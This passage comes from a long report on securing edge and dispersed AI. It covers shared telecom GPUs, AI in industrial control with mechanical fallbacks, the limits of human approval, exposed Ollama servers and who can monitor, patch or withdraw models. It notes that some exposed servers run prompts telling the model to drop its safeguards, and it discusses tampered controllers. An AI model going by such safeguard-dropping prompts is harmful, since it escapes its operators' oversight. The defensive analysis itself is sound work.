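These rules would make Gajjar's attack harder, since a power-saving application rarely needs permission to change raw measurements, but only if operators apply the rules correctly. *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN* (2025) cites an earlier O-RAN study that found no robust access control for the shared databases. A signature shows only who supplied an application. Gajjar and colleagues warn that most control platforms do not monitor applications after the operator accepts them, so harmful code can stay dormant during the checks and start later.

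The alliance is also setting up a certification programme so that outside laboratories can test products. Its *59 new or updated O-RAN technical documents released since March 2026* (2026) includes security tests for the radio unit, the part beside the antenna. Its plans for 2026 also include tests for the unit that does the heavy radio processing, whose hardware a customer's AI job might share.

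### What Salt Typhoon shows about the attackers

Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese state, broke into at least nine US telecom companies in a campaign that became public in 2024. According to Edera, the group had access for two years and reached the systems that carry out court-ordered wiretaps. The intrusions show that capable attackers want long-term access to these networks, although AI played no known part in them.

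In August 2025, security agencies from 13 countries published a joint advisory on the campaign. They reported that the attackers had broken in through publicly known flaws, mainly in routers, and had changed the routers' settings to keep their access. The agencies had not seen the attackers use any previously unknown flaws. An attacker of this kind would probably try to reach an operator's AI servers through an unpatched router or a stolen administrator account before attempting a harder attack through a shared GPU.

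AI servers would give such an intruder more to steal, including customers' prompts, camera feeds and model weights. The operator would also have thousands more machines to patch. Ericsson and AT&T advise operators to "assume the adversary is in the network, because often they are". An AI server should therefore not trust a command just because it comes from inside the operator's network.

### Whether guarded regional sites are enough

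Operators can run customers' AI jobs at regional sites instead of at the mast. These sites can have guards, cameras and locked server cabinets, like any other data centre, and AT&T already keeps its GPUs there.

This largely answers the concern about physical access. It also makes separation easier, because customers' inference doesn't have to share a GPU with radio processing. The answer is weaker for AI-RAN, because the shared computers must stay close to the antennas. Some operators have a guarded switching office near enough, but others would have to use less secure buildings.

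Guards don't protect against malicious control applications, flaws in management software or intruders who get in through a router. A regional site also serves more people than a cell site, so a successful attack there could affect a whole city.

### Testing with a hostile customer

*Intelligence as a Founding Principle* (2026) recommends testing a complete cell site under realistic radio traffic and AI load, and measuring missed deadlines and the longest delays along with power and cost. These tests need to run much longer than the laboratory experiments. Yao and colleagues recorded 50,000 slots (25 seconds of radio time) per experiment, and their replays of real traffic lasted 30 seconds, but Wu's network ran for two minutes before it stalled.

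A security test also needs an attacker. An operator could build a copy of a working site and give an independent team an ordinary customer account for a month. The team would try to delay the radio software, read another customer's data and reach the management system. Engineers would make emergency calls throughout the test, including during simulated busy hours. They would then repeat the test with the customer's jobs on a separate GPU.

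Sharing is reasonably safe for that combination of chip, driver and software if the team can neither break out of its own account nor raise the number of missed deadlines or dropped calls above the level with no customer on the machine. A major update to any of the three would require a new test. If the team succeeds on the shared GPU but fails when the customer has a separate one, the operator should pay for the second GPU.

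## How critical systems can use edge AI and still fail safely

Operational technology (OT) means the computers that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps, boilers and power lines. An AI error in OT can injure people or cut off a town's electricity. Security agencies from seven countries broadly agree that operators should use AI in OT only where its value justifies the added risk, and should never let safety depend on the AI alone.

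### What the agencies advise

The joint advice appears in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency published with eight other agencies. It has four principles:

1. Understand how AI fails, and keep staff able to run the plant without it.
2. Check whether a simpler, established tool would do the job.
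3. Decide who is responsible for the AI, and test it away from live equipment first.
4. Monitor it in use, and prepare a way to continue when it fails.

For the second principle, CISA gives the example of a hypothetical company that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. Before buying anything, the company sets targets of 25 percent less downtime, 15 percent lower maintenance costs and few false alarms. If the system misses them, the company has a reason to remove it.

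The agencies are strictest about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT because they can invent plausible but false information. They accept smaller predictive models closer to the machinery, but want a person involved wherever AI controls equipment. They also prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI, with no permanent connection back in. An attacker who takes over the AI in such a design can make it give bad advice but cannot use it to reach the controllers.

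The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, one of the nine agencies, added guidance specifically for edge AI in July 2026. It warns that models and data on local devices may be exposed, that offline devices may receive patches late, and that autonomous systems may act faster than people can intervene. Its controls fall into three groups.

| Purpose | Main controls |
|---|---|
| Detecting attacks | Watch each device for unusual behaviour. Isolate a suspect device or put it in a safe mode automatically, even when it is offline. |
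| Protecting the AI | List every AI device and rank it by the harm its failure could cause. Record its components and run only signed software and models. Give each device its own short-lived credentials, and make its data unreadable when it retires. |
| Protecting people and operations | Find out where data goes. Separate the AI from control networks. Add physical safeguards and an off switch that works without the AI's cooperation. |

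Examples of physical safeguards include emergency stops and spring-return valves, which move to a safe position when they lose power. The Centre suggests that organisations start with one real device and answer four questions about it:

1. Which decisions does it make on its own?
2. Which inputs affect those decisions?
3. What happens if it fails or an attacker takes it over?
4. What takes its place if it stops or nobody can trust it?

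### What operators gain from edge AI

Operators want local AI because it keeps working when the connection fails, keeps plant data on site and can spot faults early. The data are worth protecting because, according to CISA, network diagrams and safety documents stay useful to attackers for years, and pressure or temperature readings can reveal what a plant is doing.

Some of this work needs little hardware. *Real-Time Conveyor Belt Defect Detection via Edge TPU-Accelerated YOLOv11* (2026) describes a field test in which a Raspberry Pi 5 with a small AI accelerator checked a conveyor belt for tears and patches. The delay from camera to screen was 70 to 90 milliseconds, in which a belt moving at 2 metres per second travels at most 18 centimetres. The device sent alerts instead of continuous video. These figures show that the system was fast enough to be useful, but they don't measure how many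 breakdowns it prevented.

The power grid of PG&E, a Californian utility whose lines can start wildfires, provides better evidence of results. Gridware mounts solar-powered sensors on power poles to detect fallen wires, broken poles and branches touching a line. According to EE Power, the sensors process signals on the device and keep working during outages, and Gridware has installed about 13,000 of them with 18 utilities.

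Gridware's *Quantifying the Economic Value of Active Grid Response in High Fire-Risk Areas* (2026) summarises a study of PG&E's data from 2022 to 2025 that compared changes on circuits monitored by sensors with changes on unmonitored ones. Monitored circuits had 48 percent fewer ignitions while PG&E's "fast-trip" settings were on, and outages were typically 16 percent shorter for each customer. These settings cut the power within a fraction of a second when they detect a fault, but they can miss faults that draw little current. The sensors catch some of those faults and help crews find the damage.

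This arrangement fits the agencies' advice well because the fast-trip protection still works if a sensor fails. However, Gridware paid for the study by a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and the summary does not include the number of fires used to calculate the 48 percent. It is also unclear how much of the detection relies on an AI model running on the pole and how much on ordinary signal processing.

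Early detection doesn't always require inference at the edge. PG&E also monitors its grid from a central site, where machine-learning models flag warning signs for experts to review. T&D World's *PG&E's Continuous Monitoring Center Enhances Grid Safety and Reliability* credits the centre with intercepting 17 potential ignitions in 2025. Whether inference runs centrally or at the edge, its accuracy may not carry over from one grid to another. Idaho National Laboratory's *SI-Assisted Fault Detection* warns that accuracy can vary with the sensors, data quality and the share of power from sources such as solar panels.

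Some operators already let AI control equipment directly. Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese maker of control systems, reported that several AI agents were running the part of Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia that removes acidic gases from natural gas. In initial results, the plant used 10 to 15 percent less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, and about 5 percent less electricity. Yokogawa trained the agents in a simulator, introduced them in three phases and kept the plant's existing safety functions. The company is reporting on its own product and does not say where the models run, but savings of this size explain why operators may not want a person to approve every adjustment.

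### A medical device with a human fallback

GI Genius, which the US Food and Drug Administration authorised in 2021, helps doctors find growths during a colonoscopy. A computer in the examination room analyses the live video and draws a box around anything suspicious. In the trial that supported the authorisation, doctors found precancerous growths or cancers in 55 percent of patients with the device and 42 percent without it.

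The device only draws boxes on the video, and the doctor decides what to remove. If it fails, the doctor can continue with the ordinary video, so a crash is not dangerous in itself. Incorrect boxes can still lead to unnecessary biopsies.

The fallback depends on the doctor's own skill. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that after four Polish centres began using AI tools of this kind, doctors' detection rate in colonoscopies done without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study was observational, so something else may have caused part of the fall. But the result is a reason to take seriously CISA's warning that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when it stops.

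### A pressure controller and its relief valve

Suppose an AI controller on a factory server sets the pressure in a gas tank. The normal setting is 100 pounds per square inch (psi), and the AI may raise it to 140 when demand is high. At 150 psi, separate software sounds an alarm and stops the pump. At 170 psi, the highest pressure the tank is designed for, a mechanical relief valve opens.

A spring holds the valve shut. If the gas pushes on 2 square inches of the valve, its force at 170 psi is:

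170 × 2 = 340 pounds

The valve's spring pushes back with 340 pounds of force, so gas pushing harder than that lifts the valve and escapes. The valve has no software or network connection, so a remote attacker cannot change its limit.

**A false sensor reading.** If the sensor reads 40 psi too low, the controller, which aims for 140, lets the true pressure climb towards 180. The alarm software uses the same sensor, so when the true pressure is 170 it receives a reading of 130 and does not sound the alarm. The valve still opens. If the sensor reads 20 psi too low, the true pressure settles at 160, and neither the alarm nor the valve responds. The tank then runs closer to its limit than anyone realises. A reading that is too high wastes production, because if the true pressure is 120 and the reading jumps to 160, the software stops the pump unnecessarily.

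**A tampered model.** An altered model might request 300 psi. A simple program outside the model should reject any setting above 140, and the alarm software should stop the pump at 150. But an attacker who can alter the model may also be able to alter these programs. The Canadian Centre gives the example of someone raising an alarm threshold from 150 psi to 500. The valve would still open at 170. None of these limits would stop a model that keeps moving the pressure between 100 and 140, which could spoil the product and wear out the tank.

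If the factory loses its internet connection, a model on its own server can keep running, though it receives no updates. If the model runs elsewhere, an ordinary controller on site should detect that instructions have stopped and return to 100 psi, which makes the plant less efficient. If the controller instead holds the last setting of 140 psi after demand falls, the pressure may rise until the software stops the pump or, if that fails, the valve opens.

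| Failure | What the valve contains | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor reads 40 psi too low | Pressure above 170 psi | Escaping gas and a silent alarm |
| Sensor reads 20 psi too low | Nothing | Long-term operation at 160 psi |
| Sensor suddenly reads 40 psi too high | Nothing | A needless shutdown |
| Tampered model requests extreme pressure | Pressure above 170 psi | Escaping gas, lost production |
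| Tampered model stays within its limits | Nothing | Spoiled product and wear |
| Remote model loses its connection | Pressure above 170 psi, if the old setting becomes unsafe | Lower efficiency, or a shutdown |

The valve also has to be large enough. If the pump can add 1,200 kilograms of gas an hour and the valve can release only 1,000, the pressure keeps rising after the valve opens. Engineers have to size the valve for the pump's maximum output, even at speeds that human operators never used. They also have to send any toxic gas somewhere safe and test the valve regularly, because a corroded valve can stick.

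The main weakness in this design, as the Canadian Centre's second question reveals, is that the controller and the alarm depend on the same sensor. A second sensor of a different type, connected only to the alarm, would catch most false readings.

### When the alarm comes too late

A safeguard can work as designed and still leave the plant with a costly shutdown. In *RISK*, Abbas, Wang and Xu (2026) studied attacks that use up a plant's safety margin before anyone notices. The attacker changes settings only within their permitted limits, so no rule is broken until little time remains.

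In one example, a water tank overflows at a level of 100 and its alarm sounds at 90. By the time staff respond, an attack has pushed the level to 96, and it is rising by 1.5 units a second. The water will reach 100 in about 2.7 seconds, but the inlet valve takes 3 seconds to close, so the tank overflows even though staff do everything correctly.

Abbas and colleagues built software that searches for attacks detected too late for the system to recover. On three test systems, recovery was already impossible when the alarm sounded in 392 of the software's 517 confirmed scenarios (76 percent). This share does not describe attacks in general, since two earlier attack-generating tools that were not looking for late detection produced such cases only 7 and 8 percent of the time.

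The software also found a case of this kind in a model of a real fertiliser plant's boiler. The normal response could not restore the water level in time, and a separate protection system shut the boiler down, which prevented further harm but interrupted production. The plant's engineers confirmed the problem and arranged for staff to intervene earlier. The simulated attacker did not use or target an AI controller, but the finding applies to AI controllers because a faulty or tampered model can also make a series of small, permitted changes.

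In another of the study's examples, the emergency response itself was dangerous. Staff sent excess gas from a chemical reactor to a unit that neutralises it, but the attack had left that unit with too little capacity, which raised the risk of a toxic release. A relief valve connected to such a unit could have the same problem.

### Why a human approver may add little

Requiring a person to approve the AI's actions works only if that person has time to judge them. Nobody can assess a proposal in the 2.7 seconds before a tank overflows. Even when decisions are less urgent, there can be too many to check. A controller that proposes a change every 10 seconds makes 2,880 proposals in an eight-hour shift. If checking one properly takes 30 seconds, the operator can check at most a third of them and must approve the rest unread or hold up the process.

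Frequent false alarms cause a similar problem. Suppose a model checks a machine every minute and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of checks, or about 14 times a day. If a real fault occurs once a month, the operator sees about 430 false alarms for each real one and soon learns to dismiss them all.

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested how much AI advice helps people in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. It analysed results from 87 people, mostly chemical engineering students. One group had an AI assistant that detected faults early and listed the steps to fix them, while a comparison group had the same screens and procedures without it.

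When there were few alarms, the assistant helped a great deal. People using it reacted faster and restored the tank's pressure sooner. In the hardest test, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms, and for 18 minutes people had to keep a reactor from overheating. Those with the assistant acknowledged more alarms, but the study found no significant improvement in what happened to the reactor. Each group had only 21 people, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

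A simpler measure, filtering out less important alarms, worked better in the flood. When Amazu and colleagues compared two other groups, people with filtered alarms kept the reactor under control for longer, and fewer of them let it reach its highest temperature alarm. A plant might therefore gain more from fixing its alarms than from adding an AI adviser. The experiment tested advice, not approval of an AI's actions, but someone approving actions during a flood of alarms would also be short of attention.

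People can contribute more by setting the AI's limits in advance. In the tank example, engineers could let the AI adjust the pressure freely between 100 and 120 psi, require approval from 120 to 140 and forbid anything higher. An operator would then see a few important requests each shift and have time to check them. Anyone on duty should also be able to switch the AI off without asking permission.

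### AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure

On 5 December 2026, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned that attackers had used AI against several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI. The attackers' tools, including one called ARTEX, automate most of a break-in, from finding weak points to stealing data. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the FBI named no victims. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) adds that CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, some on critical infrastructure.

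The warning is about attackers who use AI, and the activity it describes involves login pages, cloud services and stolen passwords rather than attacks on edge models. It still matters to a plant with edge AI because an intruder with an administrator's password might reach the server that sends models and settings to the plant's devices.

The FBI advises organisations to revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected systems automatically, because these attacks move faster than people can respond. It also wants a person to approve any payment or settings change by an AI tool that reads outside material such as emails. This division works well in an office, where cutting off a computer for an hour rarely hurts anyone.

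In a plant, security software may automatically isolate a computer that is controlling a pump. This is safe only if an ordinary controller takes over immediately and brings the equipment to a safe state. Operators should practise that handover during planned maintenance, with staff ready to step in, before they let the software trigger it.

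## Who can monitor, patch and withdraw dispersed models

A developer that serves a model from its own data centre can see how people use it, refuse customers, correct faults, withdraw the model and investigate incidents. When copies run on other people's hardware, these powers pass to other parties, and in some cases nobody has them.

| Power | Model built into a phone | Managed robot fleet | Telecom operator's site | Freely downloaded model |
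|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing use | The phone's owner; the maker sees only what the phone reports | The fleet's manager | The business that runs the model there | Whoever runs the copy |
| Refusing a user | The maker can block an app, but rarely knows who is asking | The fleet's manager | The business, or the operator by ending its contract | Whoever runs the copy |
| Correcting a fault | The maker, once the phone installs the update | The robot's maker writes the fix, and the fleet's manager installs it | The business for the model, the operator for the hardware | The publisher can offer a new version, which users may ignore |
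| Withdrawing the model | The maker, on phones that go online | The fleet's manager, on robots that go online | The business or the operator | Nobody |
| Investigating an incident | Whoever has the phone and can unlock it | The fleet's manager and the maker | The business and the operator | Whoever finds the machine and can search it |

Oversight of a dispersed model depends more on who can send the machine commands than on how far the machine is from a data centre. A company with 500 robots controls their logins and logs, so it may oversee them nearly as well as a developer oversees a hosted service. A developer cannot monitor, patch or withdraw a model that someone else has downloaded and runs on a rented server, even if the server is in a guarded building.

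Investigators depend on records a device may have made while it was offline. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises security teams to have devices sign and store their log entries, then send them when the connection returns. A signature exposes later editing, but an intruder who controls the device can stop the logging. If the device also numbers its entries, investigators can at least see that some are missing.

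### The exposed Ollama servers

Ollama, a program for running models locally, normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes a 293-day scan in which two security groups, SentinelLABS and Censys, found 175,108 machines exposed this way in 130 countries. The Hacker News (2026) puts China's share at a little over 30 percent.

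The total overstates how many machines were available at any one time. About 36 percent of them appeared in the scan only once, and a core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. The total is also a poor measure of how many people run models locally, because a scan cannot detect a correctly configured machine.

About 48 percent of the machines offered tool calling, which lets a model run code or operate other software. A stranger who reaches such a machine may be able to do more than generate text at the owner's expense. At least 201 machines, about 0.1 percent of the total, used standard instructions that tell the model to drop its safeguards. The scan could detect only instructions that the machines revealed, so the true number may be higher.

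Warning the owners would be difficult. SentinelLABS could not classify the network behind 16 to 19 percent of the machines, depending on the method. Many others were on home connections, where no cloud company can switch off the server.

The models varied much less than their owners did. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma 2 were the three most common families by every measure, and 48 percent of the machines had models in the same 4-bit format. SentinelLABS calls this a "governance inversion", because thousands of people are responsible for the machines while a few companies decide what runs on them. Those companies have the most influence before they release a model, because afterwards they can publish a better version but cannot make anyone install it.

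### How slowly fixes reach devices

*Characterizing and Modeling Patching Practices of Industrial Control Systems* (2017) tracked more than 100,000 industrial devices reachable over the internet. Fewer than 30 percent were patched within 60 days of a flaw's disclosure, largely because plants wait for a planned shutdown to make changes.

Phones have also been slow to receive updates. Thomas, Beresford and Rice found in *Security Metrics for the Android Ecosystem* (2015) that Android phones received an average of 1.26 updates a year, and that about 88 percent were exposed to at least one of 11 known critical flaws. Some makers now promise seven years of updates, so this has probably improved. Neither study covers AI models, and robot makers rarely publish comparable figures.

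The number of fixes is also growing. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November 2026 that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Many robots and edge servers run Linux. At that rate, a maker that tests each release for two months would fall about 2,000 fixes behind, though many would concern parts of Linux that its devices do not use.

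### Updating a device that is often offline

A device can check the maker's signature on an update while offline, so a technician can bring the update on a memory stick. The check gives no protection if the maker's signing key leaks, and it does not show whether a newer version exists.

**Rollback protection** is meant to stop an attacker from reinstalling an old version that has a known flaw but still has a valid signature. The device keeps a hardware counter that can only go up. Once version 8 is running, the counter stands at 8 and the device rejects version 7. If version 8 turns out to be faulty, the maker has to reissue the old software as version 9, with the security fix added. A device that has been offline since version 7 will still accept version 7.

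An attacker who controls the connection can also hide new versions from the device. To counter this, the maker can send a signed notice that identifies the latest version and expires after, say, a week. Once the notice expires, a device with a correct clock can detect that it may be out of date, but it cannot distinguish an attack from an ordinary loss of signal.

In a staged release, the maker updates a small group of robots first and waits for problems. Suppose an update breaks one robot in 500. Releasing it to a whole fleet of 100,000 would break about 200 robots, while releasing it to 1,000 first would break about two, with a 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or 86 percent, chance of at least one failure. The remaining robots keep the old flaw while the maker waits, which is dangerous if attackers start exploiting it within hours. A robot that reports nothing may be offline or broken, so the maker should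 count confirmed successes before continuing.

In remote attestation, the maker sends the device a fresh random number to include in its report, so an attacker cannot replay an old report. An offline device cannot answer. It can store reports to send later, but the maker learns of a problem only when the device reconnects.

Attestation can still limit how long an offline device keeps working. The Canadian Centre suggests issuing credentials only to devices that pass attestation, and encrypting a model so that only one device can use it. A fleet manager could combine these ideas by giving each robot a model decryption key that expires after seven days. A stolen robot, or one that missed a recall, would then lose access to the model within a week.

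The same seven days are also the longest an honest user can go without a connection. With a 30-day key, a mine or a ship could keep working through a long loss of signal, but a dangerous model could also run for another month. The limit should depend on what happens when the model stops. A delivery robot can have a short limit, while a medical device needs a long one or a safe way to work without the model. Expiry also doesn't stop a thief who has already copied the readable weights.

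### Criminals and cheap open models

On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), attackers were pairing automated tools designed for authorised security testing with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The tools work quickly, search exhaustively and cost little to run.

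The agency did not say how many attackers used open models and how many used resold access. The difference matters because a commercial provider can close a reseller's accounts, but nobody can withdraw a model that has already been downloaded.

Open models do not necessarily run on small devices. Lawfare cites an independent evaluation in which the Chinese open-weight model Kimi 2.5 performed competitively on structured cybersecurity tasks, although it was worse than the leading American models at finding and exploiting flaws. Kimi's developer released it only about two months after one of those models. Kimi has about a trillion weights, which take up about 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each. An attacker would usually have to rent servers to run it, and the rental company can refuse the customer.

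The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses attackers exploited were new, that the tools did not let attackers do anything a typical attacker couldn't already do, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also noisy enough to detect easily, though later tools may be quieter.

This is a strong reply to the claim that open models have made defence hopeless. It is less reassuring for owners of edge devices, because good practice includes fast patching and many of these devices get patches late. On 1 December the NCSC reported that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC advised exposing fewer systems to the internet and patching within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). A factory that can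 patch only during a yearly shutdown should therefore focus on keeping its devices off the internet.

### Rules that count data centres

Some AI policies measure risk by computing power. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that governments can regulate computing power because large clusters can be detected, chips can be counted and few companies make the best ones.

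These advantages apply much better to training than to inference. A data-centre chip performing 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 790 years to complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations, while 10,000 such chips would need 29 days. A developer therefore has to gather thousands of chips, which authorities can find. By contrast, a model with 8 billion weights needs about 5 trillion operations for a 300-token answer. The training run takes as many operations as roughly two trillion such answers, and nobody can detect a laptop generating one of them.

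Dispersed inference undermines rules that depend on monitoring how people use a model or on switching it off at a data centre. It weakens rules about training less, because a government can still require a developer to report a large training run and test the model before releasing it. But other developers can later fine-tune or distil the model with far less computing power, and their work may never reach a reporting threshold.

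Limits on chip sales also remain partly effective, because large amounts of inference still need many good chips. If all 23,000 machines in the core of the Ollama scan each produced 50 tokens a second, together they would produce about 1.15 million. Three of the 72-GPU racks in Nvidia's MLPerf test could match that while running a much larger model. Someone who wants to run thousands of capable AI agents at once therefore still needs a data centre or a lot of rented capacity. Chip limits cannot prevent small-scale misuse, because phones, gaming cards and chips already sold are enough for it.

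Product rules do not depend on counting computers. A government can hold a manufacturer responsible for a robot's security whether the model runs in the robot or in another country. This works for companies that sell products, but poorly for anonymous publishers of models.

### Local control as protection

People who run their own models can avoid surveillance by a provider, which matters if they distrust whoever holds the powers described above. A provider that can examine requests for signs of crime can also be forced to hand over a journalist's questions. Intruders target monitoring systems too, as Salt Typhoon did when it gained access to wiretap systems.

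The power to withdraw a product has similar risks. In 2022, Russian troops stole farm machines worth nearly $5 million from a dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine, and someone locked the machines remotely after they arrived in Chechnya, CNN reported. A manufacturer under political pressure could also lock out farmers who had paid for their tractors, and an intruder who stole the manufacturer's credentials could lock out everyone. The US order that shut down Claude Fable 5 in June likewise cut off customers who had done nothing wrong.

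These are good reasons to let people own models that nobody else can disable. They are less persuasive for a robot that can injure a bystander, because the bystander never agreed to the owner's choice. It would be reasonable to let the owner refuse ordinary updates and telemetry but keep the robot's independent speed and force limits in place whatever model it runs. For remote shutdown of a large fleet, the maker could require two signatures, its own and the customer's, so that neither a stolen key nor a government order to one company is enough to shut the fleet down. This would slow an urgent recall when the customer refuses to sign.

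### What EU law requires now

Two EU laws assign some of these powers as duties, and many of the duties have not begun.

| Duty | Law | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Makers report exploited flaws and severe incidents | Cyber Resilience Act | 11 September 2026 |
| Makers provide security updates, usually for at least five years | Cyber Resilience Act | 11 December 2027 |
| Developers of general-purpose models answer Commission requests to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | AI Act | Enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
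| Providers correct, withdraw, disable or recall faulty AI in listed high-risk uses, such as critical infrastructure | AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duty for high-risk AI in regulated products | AI Act | 2 August 2028 |

The Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", from baby monitors to apps (The Brussels Times, *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*, 2026). The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page sets out the deadlines. A maker that learns of an attack on its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, or within a month for a severe incident. The reports go to a national response team and usually to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

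The reporting period starts when the maker becomes aware of the attack. A maker that receives no telemetry, perhaps to protect its customers' privacy, may not find out for months. Even a maker that finds out quickly may not know which products contain the faulty part. Doc McConnell of the security company Finite State says in The IT Nerd's *In just 20 days, manufacturers face EU’s new vulnerability reporting mandates* (2026) that many companies lack accurate lists of the software in their products. Finite State sells help with this problem, but the slow repair of copied code in AI servers supports McConnell's claim.

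From December 2027, makers will also have to fix flaws throughout a support period. The Act's text, as reproduced by Springlex, sets a minimum of five years unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Updates must be free and, where possible, separate from new features, according to *Provide security updates throughout the support period*. Separating them should help factories, which can test a small security fix faster than a full new version. According to Sorena AI (2026), each update must stay available for at least 10 years, so the owner of a robot that has been in storage can still get the updates it missed. These duties generally do not cover robots sold before the deadline, but the reporting duty does.

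The Act applies to products supplied as part of a commercial activity, even free ones, so it does not cover a hobbyist who publishes a model. A company that builds the hobbyist's model into a robot is the robot's manufacturer under the European Union definition and has to deal with the model's flaws itself.

The AI Act gives authorities more direct power over models, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard, on quality management.

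The amendment also clarified which AI counts as a safety component. A system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Saving energy or improving performance does not qualify. A provider could therefore argue that an AI controller meant only to make a gas plant more efficient has no safety function, even if an error could raise the pressure. An independent relief valve is more important in such a plant because the legal requirements for the AI may be too weak for the hazard.

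Under Article 93 of the *EU AI Act*, the Commission can already request a recall of a general-purpose model. A company that hosts its model could comply in hours. The publisher of an open model could take down the official download, but every existing copy would keep working. The July amendment partly accounts for this difference. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent. Under the amendment, the corrections expected of a provider should be reasonable given how it distributed the system, including as an open-source release.

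### Checking a fleet by surprise

A maker's dashboard is poor evidence that oversight works, because it shows only devices that report. If 95,000 of 100,000 robots are online and all 95,000 have the latest update, the dashboard shows 100 percent of robots as updated. The other 5,000 may be broken, stolen or still in use with an unpatched flaw.

An independent inspector should choose devices at random from sales records and check them in person. If 300 randomly chosen robots all have the fix, the inspector can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the fleet lacks it. Robots that the inspector cannot find should count as failures, since their maker cannot find them either.

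The maker should also run unannounced drills. In one, it would send a harmless update marked as urgent and record how many devices had installed it after a day, a week and a month. In another, testers would try to install an old signed version, hide the new one from a device and use a robot whose key had expired. The maker would then withdraw a test model from part of the fleet, while engineers checked that each robot stopped safely and that no other customer lost service.

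To check whether investigators can trace an incident, testers could stage one on an offline robot and give them only the records that the robot later sends. The investigators should be able to identify the model version, the command, and the person or program that issued it. The results would be most useful if makers published them in the same format each year, along with the number of devices they could not reach.
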